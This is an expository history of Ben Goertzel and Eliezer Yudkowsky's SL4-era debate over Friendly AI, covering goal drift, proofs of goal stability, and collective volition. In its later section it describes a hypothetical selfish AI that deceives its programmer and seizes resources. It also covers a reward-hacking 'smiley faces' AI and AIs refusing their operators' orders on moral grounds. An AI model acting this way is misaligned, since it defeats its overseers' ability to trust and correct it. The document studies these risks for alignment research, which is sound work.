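# Ben Goertzel and Eliezer Yudkowsky's dispute over Friendly AI on the SL4 mailing list

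## Who was arguing, and what each wanted to build

From 2000 to about 2005, two AI designers, Ben Goertzel and Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued by email over how to make a self-improving artificial intelligence safe for people. Both expected someone to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to think and learn across many fields as people do, and expected it to rewrite its own code until it far surpassed its makers. Yudkowsky wanted a theory of "Friendly AI" before anyone built such a system. This was his name for an AI that has the goal of doing what is good for people and keeps that goal as it improves itself. Goertzel doubted that any theory could guarantee this, and expected to learn how to make AI safe by building a system and teaching it.

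Most of the exchanges took place on SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky ran about superhuman AI and the Singularity, the point at which technology produces smarter-than-human intelligence. On 8 February 2002, Yudkowsky announced the list's first online chat in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (Yudkowsky, 2002). He described SL4 there as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, with moderators and a preference for advanced topics over the basics. Some of the argument also took place on the Extropians list, a broader forum for people interested in using technology to outgrow human limits.

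Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that began in 2000 and later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). When *Making HAL Your Pal* (McCullagh, 2001) profiled him in Wired on 19 April 2001, he was 21 and had spent eight months writing an essay on Friendly AI. The institute meant to build an AGI itself, starting with a "seed AI" that would repeatedly improve its own design until it exceeded human intelligence. The organisation was still tiny on 18 May 2004, when its bulletin to SL4, *The SIAI Voice* (Emerson, 2004), listed two confirmed members of the development team, including Yudkowsky, and asked donors to match a $10,000 fund for his "subsistence salary". The bulletin also stated the institute's policy that the theory of Friendly AI had to be sufficiently complete "before the project can responsibly begin".

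### Friendliness as the only supergoal

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length document of 15 June 2001, was the first full version of that theory. The theory rests on the difference between a supergoal, which a mind wants for its own sake, and a subgoal, which it wants only as a means to a supergoal. Getting into the car is a subgoal of driving to work, which is a subgoal of doing one's job, which is a subgoal of making money. Someone who loses the job also loses that reason to get into the car.

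The AI Yudkowsky had in mind would assign value to events in this way, based on what it predicted they would lead to. In his example, a mind is considering an action A. It rates the future with A at 23.75 and the future without it at 8.94, so A is worth 14.81. An event E has no value of its own, but if it has an 83% chance of bringing A about, it inherits 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If one of A's consequences later loses value, so that A is worth only 10.06, the value of E drops to 8.35.

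Friendliness is the sole supergoal in this structure. The AI pursues everything else, including self-improvement, only as a means to Friendliness. It predicts that improving itself will produce a more capable future AI, which will do more good if it is Friendly. The AI would therefore have no reason to make a rewrite that it expected to leave its successor hostile or indifferent. Yudkowsky stressed that Friendliness does not "overrule" competing goals in such a system, because a goal that does not lead to Friendliness never looks desirable to the AI.

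Programmers might want a young AI to spend its time improving itself instead of doing small favours for the people around it. Yudkowsky warned them against making self-improvement a second supergoal with a higher value, which he called an incorrect "hack". He said they should instead ask why they want the AI to improve itself, find that the reason is the good a stronger Friendly AI could do, and give the AI that reason.

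The chain's reliability depends on how well the AI predicts and how well it understands what Friendliness means. Goertzel's main theoretical objection would be that this understanding could degrade over many rewrites, a problem known as goal drift.

### A will of its own

Yudkowsky did not intend the "sole supergoal" as a master command or a modern version of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He hoped to create "not bureaucratic obedience, but the solidity and reliability of a living, Friendly will", and he did not think the field's work lay in writing "endless lists of proscriptions" for an AI to obey. His working idea was that a Friendly AI should avoid causing involuntary pain, death or alteration, and try to fulfil the requests of sentient beings. But he considered this "content" a small part of the design. An AI also had to be able to learn what Friendliness is and, above all, to want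 to learn it. He thought only this last problem was unique to Friendly AI. Programmers would almost certainly make mistakes about ethics, he argued, so they needed an AI that would find the mistakes and want to repair them.

A year later, on 27 June 2002, Yudkowsky (2002) tested this on a hard case in *Military Friendly AI*, a post to SL4 about whether a Friendly AI could work for an army. He said he would have liked to answer no, but could not derive that answer from his theory. He argued that if a researcher sincerely believed a war was right, a young AI could advise commanders or even control a weapon without "moral damage". If the war later proved unjust, the grown AI should say "Oops" and get over it. The damage would come from researchers who told the AI things they did not themselves believe, or who gave bad feedback to the parts of it that correct moral errors.

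He explained this by imagining that the institute sold small AIs for targeting advertisements, and a customer complained that one of them refused to target cigarette ads. The institute, he wrote, would refund the money "and then have an enormous celebration", because the AI would have found a flaw in its programmers' moral arguments. If an AI refused to fight, he thought, a military project would more likely force it to comply. He also doubted that an army could give copies of one Friendly AI to both sides of a war, because at least one copy would probably stop fighting if the two could talk. He saw a danger that "the commanders might want a docile tool and therefore cripple moral development", and added that a company could do the same.

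In the message, Yudkowsky makes clear what he wanted but explains much less about how to achieve it. Celebrating the AI's refusal makes sense only if the refusal is a correct moral judgement, and Yudkowsky offered the programmers no way to tell such a refusal from a fault in what the AI had learned.

### Webmind and Novamente

Goertzel came to the list with a company and a large program. He had been a professor of mathematics, psychology and computer science and had written four academic books about the mind before he co-founded the firm that became Webmind Inc. Goertzel (2001) recalled in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* that the company planned to create and sell the first truly intelligent computer program, and to pay its bills in the meantime by using parts of the program to predict financial markets. The money ran out at the start of April 2001. According to the Real AI Institute,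 the group of former employees who continued the work, the staff had by then written 750,000 lines of Java code. They thought they were perhaps three quarters of the way to their goal, an estimate that now looks very optimistic.

The program, also called Webmind, was a network of nodes and links. In *The Webmind AI Engine*, Goertzel (2001) explained that each node stands for a whole thing, such as a text, a concept, a series of numbers or a procedure for acting, and each link stands for a relation between nodes, such as similarity. Activation spreads along the links, so a node connected to important nodes tends to become important itself, and more important nodes get more processor time. Other processes move through the network, adding links, drawing uncertain inferences, and merging or splitting nodes to form new ideas. Goertzel expected intelligence to emerge from all of these parts working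 together.

Webmind's goals were also nodes. It would start with a few: make users happy, keep memory use away from the danger level, and create new information. It would then make new goals, related to the existing ones "as subgoals or supergoals". Webmind could therefore place a new goal above the ones its programmers had given it, whereas Yudkowsky's Friendly AI would have one fixed source of value at the top. Goertzel planned to begin with a simple "Baby Webmind", teach it about the world step by step, and eventually let it rewrite its own source code. In April 2001 he thought a first version was 18 to 24 months away if he found the funding, and self-rewriting a couple of years beyond that.

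Instead, Goertzel began work in mid-2001 on Novamente, Webmind's successor, which kept the nodes and links, including the goals among them. *Goertzel CV May 2021* (Goertzel, 2021) lists him as chief executive and chief scientist of Novamente LLC from 2001 to 2011. In *Novamente goal system*, posted to SL4 on 8 March 2002, Goertzel (2002) said that Novamente had no "intrinsically hierarchical goal system", but that its operators could produce something close to Yudkowsky's hierarchy by adjusting its settings. They would constantly pump activation into a node called MaximizeFriendliness and encourage the system to form links that represent its other goals as subgoals of that one.

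Novamente was to learn by what Goertzel called experiential interactive learning. In *Experiential Interactive Learning with Novamente*, Goertzel (2004) pictured the system controlling a figure in a simulated world alongside two human-controlled figures, a teacher and a student. He borrowed the arrangement from psychologists who teach language to parrots. The teacher would describe what happened ("Novababy walked toward the wall") and ask questions about it, and the student would demonstrate good answers. Novamente was to learn English from thousands of such scenes, and then learn to improve parts of its own code. Goertzel hoped it would also learn cooperation from tasks that consisted of helping others.

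None of this had happened yet. In August 2004 Goertzel estimated that the design was roughly half implemented, and wrote that the team had not done "any actual work" on experiential learning with it. This matters for judging the whole dispute because Goertzel proposed to learn about safety by experiment, but had no system on which to run the experiments when most of these messages were written.

### Goertzel's message of 1 October 2000

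Goertzel's earliest surviving statement on the subject is a reply he sent to SL4 on 1 October 2000, after a list member asked whether he worried about runaway AI, or about what people might do with an AI they could control. The next day Brian Atkins, a director of the Singularity Institute, forwarded it to the Extropians list during a quarrel with someone who wanted a temporary halt to AI work. The forwarded copy is in Atkins (2000), *Re: Pointless Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*.

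Goertzel had no "big" concerns about an AI turning evil from its own motives. "I do worry, though, about evil humans using AI in evil ways," he wrote. Animals evolved among predators and prey, but he expected AI systems on the internet to grow up serving people. The useful ones would succeed, he thought, and nothing would give them an urge for aggression. He did not claim to know what they would be like once they stopped being servants.

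He then pasted in pages from a forthcoming book about a future society of Webminds. He argued that programmers can give a Webmind compassion by making its happiness rise whenever it senses that those it deals with are happy. Compassion alone would produce a community of contented morons. Combined with rewards for finding patterns and satisfying users, it should make the group more intelligent, because each member would want to give the others good answers. But if somebody releases a selfish Webmind, it can exploit the rest. Others then see that selfishness is rewarded, and the compassionate society dissolves. A central authority that licensed only compassionate Webminds would fail, because nobody owns the internet. The remaining option was "social ostracism", in which compassionate Webminds would have to refuse to deal with selfish ones, even at a short-term disadvantage to themselves.

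Goertzel acknowledged that selfishness is hard to recognise from outside, that selfish Webminds would learn to fake the signs of compassion, and that some harmless eccentrics would end up as outcasts. Rival communities might also form, each judging the other bad, but he doubted that they would go to war, since Webminds could change themselves much faster than people can. To support the claim that compassion makes a group more intelligent, he mentioned simulations but gave no details, and he said that he had not yet built a large network of Webminds. He based the remedy of ostracism on intuition and on an analogy with human societies, including his own school years.

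The scheme also needs many AIs of roughly equal power, so that exclusion harms the AI that is excluded. Yudkowsky's default case was a single seed AI that nobody could exclude from anything. In *Re: \`friendly AI' research*, posted to the Extropians list on 24 October 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) attributed the difference to takeoff speed, because Goertzel seemed to imagine an AI that grew slowly and stayed within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to talk him out of this, or at least to persuade him that designers should prepare for the faster case.

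### The tone of the argument and the surviving record

The two men were on good terms. *Creating Friendly AI* opens with praise from Goertzel, who called it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". Yudkowsky (2002) wrote *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, his main paper on how to build a mind, for a book that Goertzel was editing with Cassio Pennachin. Goertzel wrote the March 2002 message on Novamente's goals because Yudkowsky had asked for something like it. In it he called Yudkowsky's worry about an AI beyond human control "a very reasonable one", then explained why the solution did not convince him.

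The rest of the argument falls around these dates:

- 1 October 2000, SL4: Goertzel on evil humans and compassionate Webminds.
- 24 October 2000, Extropians list: Yudkowsky reports that the two have traded comments on SL4 and will go deeper once each has read the other's design documents.
- 28 January 2001, SL4: Goertzel answers an early version of Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI. He now expects AIs to drift toward indifference to humans, a darker view than he had held in October. The text is on his blog, in Goertzel (2001), *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather*.
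- 15 June 2001: the Singularity Institute publishes *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*.
- 8 March 2002, SL4: Goertzel describes Novamente's goal system and raises goal drift.
- 17 February 2004: Goertzel sets out his own ethics for superhuman AI in an essay on his website, *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004).
- 18 May 2004, SL4: the institute's bulletin repeats that theory must come before the AI project.

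The record is partial and survives in copies. The October 2000 message survives in Atkins's forward, and the January 2001 exchange on Goertzel's blog, which dates the posts but may not give the exact hour or day of the emails. For 2002 and later, there is a web copy of the SL4 archive generated in July 2013. Messages from 2002 in that copy contain a web address that the institute adopted only later, so somebody has altered at least the links. Checking the rest would require the original mail files. Readers who looked for those files in 2011, when the list had long been quiet, found another copy of the web pages instead.

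## Theory: whether an AI's goals survive its own rewriting

Goertzel's first argument against lasting Friendliness came from evolution. In two messages that he copied to his blog on 28 January 2001, he accepted a good deal of Yudkowsky's case. AIs would not have evolved among predators or fought over mates, and they could remove traits they disliked in themselves, so he expected them to be mentally healthier than people. He did not think this would keep them friendly. (The blog copy does not name the mailing list. Its heading addresses "sysopmind", the name of Yudkowsky's website, so SL4 is the likely one.)

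A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a system reaches the same final state, much as rain falling anywhere in a valley flows into the same lake. Goertzel had experimented with genetic algorithms, programs that copy candidate solutions with random changes and keep the best. In his experience the starting point hardly mattered, because the population ended up wherever the basin was large. He expected something like natural selection among AIs too, since they could copy themselves without limit and computer resources are finite. If "indifferent to humans" had a larger basin than "warm & friendly to humans", random changes would eventually make AIs indifferent, whatever their makers had intended.

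Yudkowsky asked what would create such an attractor. He pointed out that evolution needs imperfect copying, and asked why a Friendly AI would copy itself at all or, if it did, why it would let its Friendliness change in the copies. He added that if it could foresee cut-throat competition among its offspring, it would have a Friendly reason not to produce them.

Goertzel replied that he expected AIs to compete for computing power, not to murder each other. They would compete even when they shared a goal, because each would have its own hunch about how to reach it. He also expected them to find other AIs more interesting than people. He added that an AI that thinks of a promising change to itself, but cannot predict the effects, might sensibly try the change on a clone first. Among such AIs, he said, friendliness to humans might be "number 5,347 on their priority list". Yudkowsky suggested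 that designers apply selection pressures of their own, so that the first AIs able to reproduce unaided would want to ensure Friendliness in their offspring. Goertzel thought those first AIs probably would, but he doubted that "the 99'th generation after that" would.

The clone is a good answer, since a Friendly AI could run that experiment for Friendly reasons. The rest of the argument is weaker. Genetic algorithms change their candidates blindly, and Goertzel gave no evidence about the size of either basin. He also assumed that Friendliness would be one weighted goal among many, whose weight could fall as others rose. In Yudkowsky's design, the other goals get all their weight from Friendliness, so drift could start only if that structure broke down or the AI's idea of Friendliness changed.

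### Small errors and shifting meanings

Goertzel took up that last possibility in his SL4 message of 8 March 2002. After showing how Novamente's operators could imitate Yudkowsky's hierarchy of goals, he asked whether the top goal would keep its meaning. He thought the AI would almost inevitably make a small error while rewriting itself that left it slightly worse at judging what is Friendly. It would then plan its next rewrite with this poorer judgement, and its notion of Friendliness could get worse each time.

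The goal could also shift without any error. In Goertzel's picture of the mind, a concept gets its meaning from its links to all the other concepts. An AI might keep a node labelled Friendliness untouched through many rewrites while its ideas of harm and of a person changed. Adding a further goal, never to let the concept change much, would be very hard to make work, because the AI would have to keep so much of its mind from changing. Goertzel allowed that a superhuman AI might invent a technique for this, but it might do so only after its idea of Friendliness had changed.

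His tentative remedy was for the AI to live among Friendly humans. People who often talk to one another tend to keep the same definitions, so the AI might keep a human-like notion of Friendliness. He added that this was not a "demonstrable panacea", and his own argument from the previous year gives one reason: if AIs come to find other AIs more interesting than people, they will take their definitions from each other.

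Two months later Goertzel compared goal systems to the weather, in a message that Yudkowsky quoted in his SL4 reply of 3 May 2002. Goertzel wrote that informal arguments about the stability of weather systems were popular until Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known in the 1970s. In a chaotic system tiny differences can grow until they change the outcome, and even people who know this cannot predict in detail how stable a particular weather system will be. He suspected that the real study of goal systems would have to wait until there were AIs of, "say, chimp intelligence" to experiment with.

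Yudkowsky rejected the comparison because weather makes no choices, whereas a mind trying to improve itself does. Anyone who saw only drift would miss "the forces that make it more than random drift". In his view, the designer has to build those forces into the AI, and has failed if an observer can look at the finished AI and see only a complex dynamical system. His reply describes success but leaves open whether anyone can achieve it. Goertzel's comparison is a warning against trusting intuitions about complex systems, and that warning also applies to his own intuition that goals would probably drift.

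### Goals that can be mistaken

Yudkowsky's main safeguard against goal drift was to distinguish a goal from the thing it refers to. He had explained this on the Extropians list on 19 February 2002, in reply to a member who wrote as Zero Powers. Zero Powers argued that nobody can impose friendliness on a superior mind, just as people evolved to want sex because it produces children but now have sex without having children. Yudkowsky answered that evolution had given people desires without the reasons for them, and had also given them ways to argue about morality and choose new moralities. He wrote that how a system changes matters in the long run, not how it starts out.

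Yudkowsky set out to keep an AI's goals from being too stable. An ordinary goal-seeking AI judges every proposed change by its present goals, and a change to those goals nearly always looks bad by that standard. He feared that its goals would be "automatically, eternally, and absolutely stable", including any mistakes its programmers had made. He therefore wanted the AI to treat its present goals as a "probabilistic approximation" of something outside them. It would have a best guess about what Friendliness is, as an astronomer has about the mass of a planet. When a programmer says "Oops", the AI has a reason to revise the guess. Treating its goals as a guess should also work against drift, because the AI has something to check its latest guess against.

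Some invented numbers, which neither man used, show how much depends on that check. Let an error of 1.00 mean that the programmers would no longer recognise the AI's goal as the one they gave it. If each rewrite adds 0.01 of error and nothing removes any, the error reaches 1.00 after 100 rewrites. If existing error also grows by 5% at each rewrite, because a poorer judge makes worse mistakes, it passes 1.00 at the 37th. Now suppose instead that each rewrite adds 0.01 but also removes a tenth of the error already there:

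new error = 0.9 × old error + 0.01

The error rises to about 0.065 after ten rewrites and eventually levels off at 0.10, where the AI removes as much error as it adds with each rewrite. With a weaker check that removes only a hundredth of the error each time, the error levels off at 1.00.

Goertzel's March message implies an objection to the correcting step. An AI that judges its idea of Friendliness by that same idea will find no error to correct, however far the idea has drifted. It needs outside evidence, such as its programmers' records or living people who can object. Yudkowsky's design and the human company in Goertzel's approach would both provide some. But the AI would still have to interpret that evidence with concepts that may also have drifted, and neither man could say how fast its ability to interpret evidence would decay.

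### Which goals might last

If some drift is unavoidable, a designer might look for goals that resist it. Goertzel (2002) tried this in his May 2002 essay *Thoughts on AI Morality*. He believed that minds organise themselves as a "dual network", in which more abstract concepts sit higher and control the more concrete ones below. Yudkowsky's hierarchy puts a concrete value, being good to humans, at the top and derives the general ones from it. Goertzel expected self-modification to reorganise such a hierarchy into a dual network, with "a total upheaval" of the AI's values in the process. He thought the risk that self-modification would defeat Yudkowsky's scheme was "extremely high", while Yudkowsky apparently thought it "fairly low". Goertzel admitted that nobody had the mathematics to settle the question.

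Goertzel proposed to build in abstract values and teach the rest. The values he called Easy were ones a programmer can define mathematically, such as creating new patterns, keeping a diversity of them, and the system's own health. Novamente had a PleasureNode, a rough counterpart of the brain's reward signals, which its programmers could wire to respond directly to new and diverse patterns. The Hard values concerned life and happiness. A young AI has no concept of either, so its teachers would have to raise its pleasure by hand when it was among happy people and hope that the lesson lasted. He thought the Hard values had "at least a prayer of survival".

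The drawback of this ordering is that the values Goertzel expected to last help people least. He himself described an AI that becomes superhuman without ever learning to tell whether a human is happy, and turns to mathematics and astronomical data instead.

In *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality*, posted to SL4 on 6 May, Yudkowsky (2002) said that Goertzel had confused a hierarchy of categories with a hierarchy of goals. "Furniture" is more abstract than "chair", but wanting furniture is not therefore a higher goal than wanting a chair. Goals tend to centre on what psychologists call basic-level categories, the middle level at which a person can still picture the thing and knows how to handle it. Yudkowsky thought much of the content of Friendliness was at this level, or could become so for an AI. He added that even very abstract goals could be stable if they stayed tied to concrete cases and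 to feedback, which might be just a programmer pressing a yes/no button. This is a fair answer to the claim that Friendliness is in the wrong place in the hierarchy. It helps less once the AI is beyond its programmers' control, which is when Goertzel expected trouble.

In February 2004, Goertzel's *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* proposed a new goal for the top of the hierarchy. His Principle of Voluntary Joyous Growth is to maximise happiness, growth and choice, where growth means an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. Yudkowsky's ideal by then was "humaneness", the qualities that people wish they had. Goertzel strongly suspected that no AI could radically improve itself and keep such a messy and particular ideal. He thought his own principle might survive because he saw happiness, growth and choice as "universal attractors" that arise in many complex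 systems. He offered loose evidence for this, arguing that evolution had produced strong wills from weaker ones and more joyful creatures from less joyful ones.

Goertzel made some concessions that count against the principle as a safeguard. He wrote that without the word "choice" it would probably not preserve humanity, since people are far from maximally happy. Even with the word, an AI would weigh people's choices against happiness and growth. He also expected a lust for power to survive self-modification if somebody programmed it in, because it too is simple and abstract, so a goal's durability does not show that it is good. He proposed testing the claim that abstract principles last longer by experimenting on simple self-modifying AIs once somebody had built them.

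### Collective volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), written in May 2004, described what a Friendly AI's goals should approximate. Yudkowsky gave the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows where it is, and cares what Fred would want if he knew too, would not simply hand him box A. Yudkowsky proposed that a Friendly AI similarly work out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together, and act where people's extrapolated wishes agree. It should need more agreement to steer people into a specific future than to prevent one. If the extrapolated wishes were too chaotic, a young AI should shut down or call a programmer rather than guess.

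The list knew this idea as collective volition. On 12 June 2004 Yudkowsky explained on SL4 that the AI should treat its own way of making decisions as a best guess at how humanity, extrapolated in this way, would decide. He opposed making the satisfaction of human wishes its goal, because the AI might then alter people to make them easy to satisfy. The proposal used the device of February 2002 and specified the decisions of extrapolated humanity as the outside standard.

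Goertzel (2005), in *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, a message sent to SL4 on 31 August 2005, questioned whether there is a single answer to approximate. He supposed that minds tend to settle into one of a few outlooks as they grow wiser, and that the same person could end up in different ones depending on surroundings. He did not think that picking the outlook most people would reach, averaged over all plausible surroundings, was a good way to set the course of the universe. He was also not satisfied with giving a human "Last Judge" a simple veto over the result.

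Goertzel's alternative was to let people study the first extrapolation, then extrapolate the wishes of those who had studied it, and repeat until successive results roughly agreed. This keeps living people in the decision, though agreement might mean only that the machine's earlier answers had persuaded them. He offered the idea mainly for amusement. He thought an accurate volition extrapolator would be far harder to build than a superhuman AI, and doubted that it would matter in practice.

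### From design to proof

In the 2002 messages described here, the arguments are based on the design of a mind, and no one asks for a mathematical proof. By May 2004 Yudkowsky was writing about an "abstract invariant", a property of the goal system that stays the same through every rewrite. He called maintaining one "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint". He said the hard part was finding an invariant that would not lead the AI to wipe out humanity. An AI trained to make people smile, for instance, might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

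He asked for proof explicitly in a message to SL4 on 21 January 2005. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Technical definitions of FAI*, defined Friendliness as "an invariant which you can prove a recursively self-improving optimizer obeys". The AI would verify its own code, with an allowance for faulty transistors. He divided the work into four problems:

- Describe a class of invariants that such proofs can handle.
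- Build an AI that proves it follows a given invariant.
- Find a reliable way to turn a human intention into an invariant.
- "Intend something good."

Such a proof would answer Goertzel's argument about compounding errors, because each rewrite would add almost no error to the formal goal. But the goal itself could still be badly defined. Yudkowsky's example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reward-maximising agent, which no computer can run in full. Somebody might build a practical version that provably keeps the goal of maximising its "reward channel". The theorem would still hold if this version made the channel a counter inside itself, or sacrificed human lives to protect the channel. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to check the invariant against its programmers' intentions as well, with perhaps 90% confidence, and said he was still trying to figure out how.

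Goertzel (2008), in *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*, introduced his own mathematical paper, which treats self-modification as the repeated application of a function to a goal. He thought it suggested that some goals people care about "might plausibly be preserved", but he warned his blog's readers not to "be fooled into thinking I've proved anything there". One reader objected to giving an AI a separate goal of preserving its goals, arguing that the AI would help less if it had to trade helpfulness off against another goal, and that a helpful AI normally has a reason to stay helpful anyway. Yudkowsky had said much the same about self-improvement in 2001.

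The two men's positions moved closer in March 2010. Goertzel's post *Creating Predictably Beneficial AGI* (2010) discussed "provably Friendly AI", and Yudkowsky commented that he meant a proof about the AI's thinking, not about good results in the physical world. It would show that the AI tries to maximise a certain goal, given its beliefs, and continues to do so as it modifies itself. Goertzel revised the post to include the comment, and wrote that he worried a Friendly mind might not lead to a good outcome. In his extreme example, aliens destroy any planet that produces a being with an IQ over 1000, so the AI dooms everyone through no fault of its own.

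Three days later, Goertzel (2010), in *Chinese Parent Theorem*, sketched an AI with a fixed outside component that looks after its goal. The name comes from a friend's joke that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional Chinese parent to nag it about its original goals. The "parent" scores possible futures, and a fixed program picks whichever new operating program seems most likely to score well. The AI's goal includes keeping this arrangement in place. Goertzel conjectured that one could prove such an AI would keep its goal if the parent worked as intended and nobody tampered with the hardware, but he did not finish the proof.

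Goertzel now thought that preserving a formally defined goal was "probably not that hard" with some limits on self-modification, but that it was hard to update the goal as the world changed without losing its spirit. Yudkowsky had divided the problem in a similar way in 2004. *GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014) later gave an "informal but careful argument" that another such architecture might keep its initial goals.

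He still opposed making AGI wait for a proof. He named the Singularity Institute's position the "Scary Idea". In the summary quoted in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, this is the belief that advancing toward AGI without a "provably non-dangerous" design will very probably end the human race. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, gave three objections to seeking such a proof:

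- It would probably need dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics.
- It would need a formal definition of Friendliness, and moral philosophers have struggled for a long time to formalise human morality.
- If it depended on the AI's surroundings, it would need a formal description of the physical world, and physics has no complete theory.

Goertzel and Pitt said they would love to be wrong, but concluded that guaranteed Friendliness "is not achievable" and that developers should try to improve the odds instead. One of their nine suggestions was to develop "stable, hierarchical goal systems", though ten years earlier Goertzel had doubted that such systems would work. The objection about physics does not address the internal proof that Yudkowsky had described in 2010. The objection about defining Friendliness is stronger, and Yudkowsky had already included it in his list of problems.

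The institute, by then renamed MIRI, ran into a difficulty with proof itself. According to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, it wanted proof so that each self-modification would not carry a significant independent risk of catastrophe. An AI with a separate 1% chance of catastrophe at every rewrite has only a 37% chance of avoiding one over 100 rewrites. A "tiling" agent approves successors like itself, as one tile follows another. Suppose it accepts a successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will be safe, and the successor takes only actions that it can prove safe. The agent must then trust that whatever its successor proves is true.

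An agent cannot prove in general that whatever a successor using the same logic proves is true. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, which implies that a consistent system of the relevant kind cannot prove this about itself. The agent could trust a successor that used a weaker logic, but then each generation's logic would be weaker than the last. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle in 2013, but left open how an agent that reasons in probabilities should judge its successors.

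Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, proposed a method that resembles the worked example above. The AI has a "metagoal" alongside its ordinary goals, which is to make each change to those goals smaller than the last. Let G(t) be the goals at time t, N the interval between checks, and d a measure of how far apart two sets of goals are. The rule is then:

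d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t−N)), with c less than 1

If c is 0.9 and the first change is 0.01, all the changes together could never move the goals more than 0.10 from where they began. In real systems, though, Goertzel expected random events to keep disturbing the AI, so he predicted that the changes would shrink to a small, steady "tremor" rather than to zero.

Goertzel only sketched his proofs, and he listed ways the method could fail. The metagoal might be too weak, or self-modification might gradually erode it. A rare shock might be too large. The measure d might not capture the way the goals were drifting. He also rejected unchangeable components like those he had relied on in 2010, because he thought the adaptable parts of an advanced AI would find ways around them.

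Another problem with the mathematics is that many small changes can add up to a large one, even when the size of each is limited. Goertzel's argument against unlimited drift therefore depends on the stronger claim that the whole system settles into the same stable pattern from any starting point. Taken literally, this means that two copies of the AI with opposite goals would end up with the same range of goals, whatever their programmers had chosen. Goertzel had drawn that conclusion from his genetic algorithms in January 2001, as a reason to expect Friendliness to disappear.

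## Thought experiments: whether safety can be learned by raising an AI

The arguments about goal drift assume an AI that starts out with a good goal. In February 2003, on a separate mailing list for people interested in building AGI, Goertzel and Yudkowsky argued about an earlier step, whether people who teach a young AI to be good can tell that they have succeeded. The web copies of their messages are undated, but the month is very probably right, because another message to the list mentions the recent threads on the Friendliness of uncomputable AIs and contains a bookshop link with a time code for 13 February 2003. Goertzel's side survives mainly in the passages that Yudkowsky quoted in a long reply.

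Yudkowsky had tried to state Goertzel's plan as Goertzel would. "AI morality is a matter of experiential learning," he wrote, for the programmers as well as for the AI. In this summary, the programmers reinforce the AI's good behaviour and discover the deep moral problems by raising it. They start with an informal theory because nobody can realistically work out an elaborate one in advance. The hardest part is getting an AI to work at all, and anyone who does will learn from doing it how to make a moral one.

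Goertzel called this "almost a good summary", but said it missed how uncertain he was. He was not at all sure that an informal theory would be enough to produce an AI whose later development was good for people and AIs. He thought it might become clear, as the work advanced, that nobody could proceed safely without a systematic theory. But he was not convinced anyone knew enough to write one yet, and he expected to learn enough only by experimenting with AGI systems.

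Yudkowsky thought this correction changed little, because Goertzel was still relying on experiments to find out whether he needed a theory. Yudkowsky argued that some basic mistakes produce no surprising results until it is too late, and that the danger of working without a model was that "you can't compute how dangerous it is not to have a model".

### The selfish AI

His example was a programmer who falsely believes that all morality rests on rational self-interest and that an AI's intelligence can grow at most linearly. The programmer therefore builds an absolutely selfish AI. While it is young, it gets most of its information from the programmer, who can also punish it. The programmer tells it that cooperation serves its own interests, which is true for now. The AI cooperates, as the programmer's theory predicts.

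To explain why selfish agents cooperate, the programmer has to explain deception, because some forms of cooperation exist to guard against it. Eventually the AI becomes intelligent enough to see that, contrary to what the programmer believes, a superintelligence would gain more from turning people into computronium (matter rearranged to do computing) than from trading with them. The AI also sees that its own intelligence is growing faster than the programmer thinks.

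The AI now has a reason to deceive and knows how. It gives the programmer a plausible theory in which selfish cooperation between humans and AIs leads to enormous wealth. It works out that the programmer expects it to become about as clever as Einstein, so it makes a modest offer to design a much better antibiotic if allowed to experiment with protein synthesis. Yudkowsky then writes, "A year later, the solar system is pure computronium." He thought it would take much less than a year, but used that figure because Goertzel expected AIs to improve more slowly.

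Yudkowsky called this a "silent catastrophic failure". It is a stronger case than a warning that AIs might lie, because the programmer is at first right about the AI's goals. The programmer wanted a selfish AI and built one, so even a perfect method for reading its mind would reveal nothing alarming at this stage. The programmer is wrong about what a selfish AI will do once it is powerful, which a weak AI cannot demonstrate.

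Goertzel agreed that a silent failure could clearly happen, but he had read nothing by Yudkowsky that supported even an intuitive estimate of its probability. Yudkowsky answered that nobody could prove the probability formally, because it depends on the kinds of mistakes people tend to make. He added that "every human error in AI morality I have encountered so far" could be extrapolated to a failure of this type. That is weak evidence about how often such failures would happen, since Yudkowsky did the extrapolating himself. Goertzel was also not much like the programmer in the story, since he wanted to teach compassion rather than selfishness.

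How much people can learn from an AI's good behaviour depends on how well a dangerous AI would imitate it. Suppose programmers think their AI is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and a safe AI would pass every test. If a dangerous AI would also pass every test, 50 passes leave the probability of danger at 50%. If a dangerous AI would instead have an independent 5% chance of failing each test, its chance of passing all 50 is 0.95^50, or about 0.077. After 50 passes, the probability of danger then falls to about 7%.

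Yudkowsky's selfish AI passes every test. Goertzel's plan depends on dangerous AIs failing some tests while people can still respond, but he does not describe such a failure in the passages Yudkowsky quoted.

In 2008 Yudkowsky used his example of an AI that makes tiny smiley faces to argue against Bill Hibbard's proposal to control an AI through what it learned to recognise as human happiness. In the passage quoted in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, the AI "appears to work fine during development" and fails only once it is smarter than its programmers. It does not need to deceive anybody, because it makes people smile until it finds an easier way to get the same signal. Experiments have a better chance of revealing this problem. The programmers could show the young AI a tiny drawing of a face and see whether it treats the drawing as a smile. But to think of that test,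 they would need some idea of what could go wrong.

### AIXI and the "practice loss"

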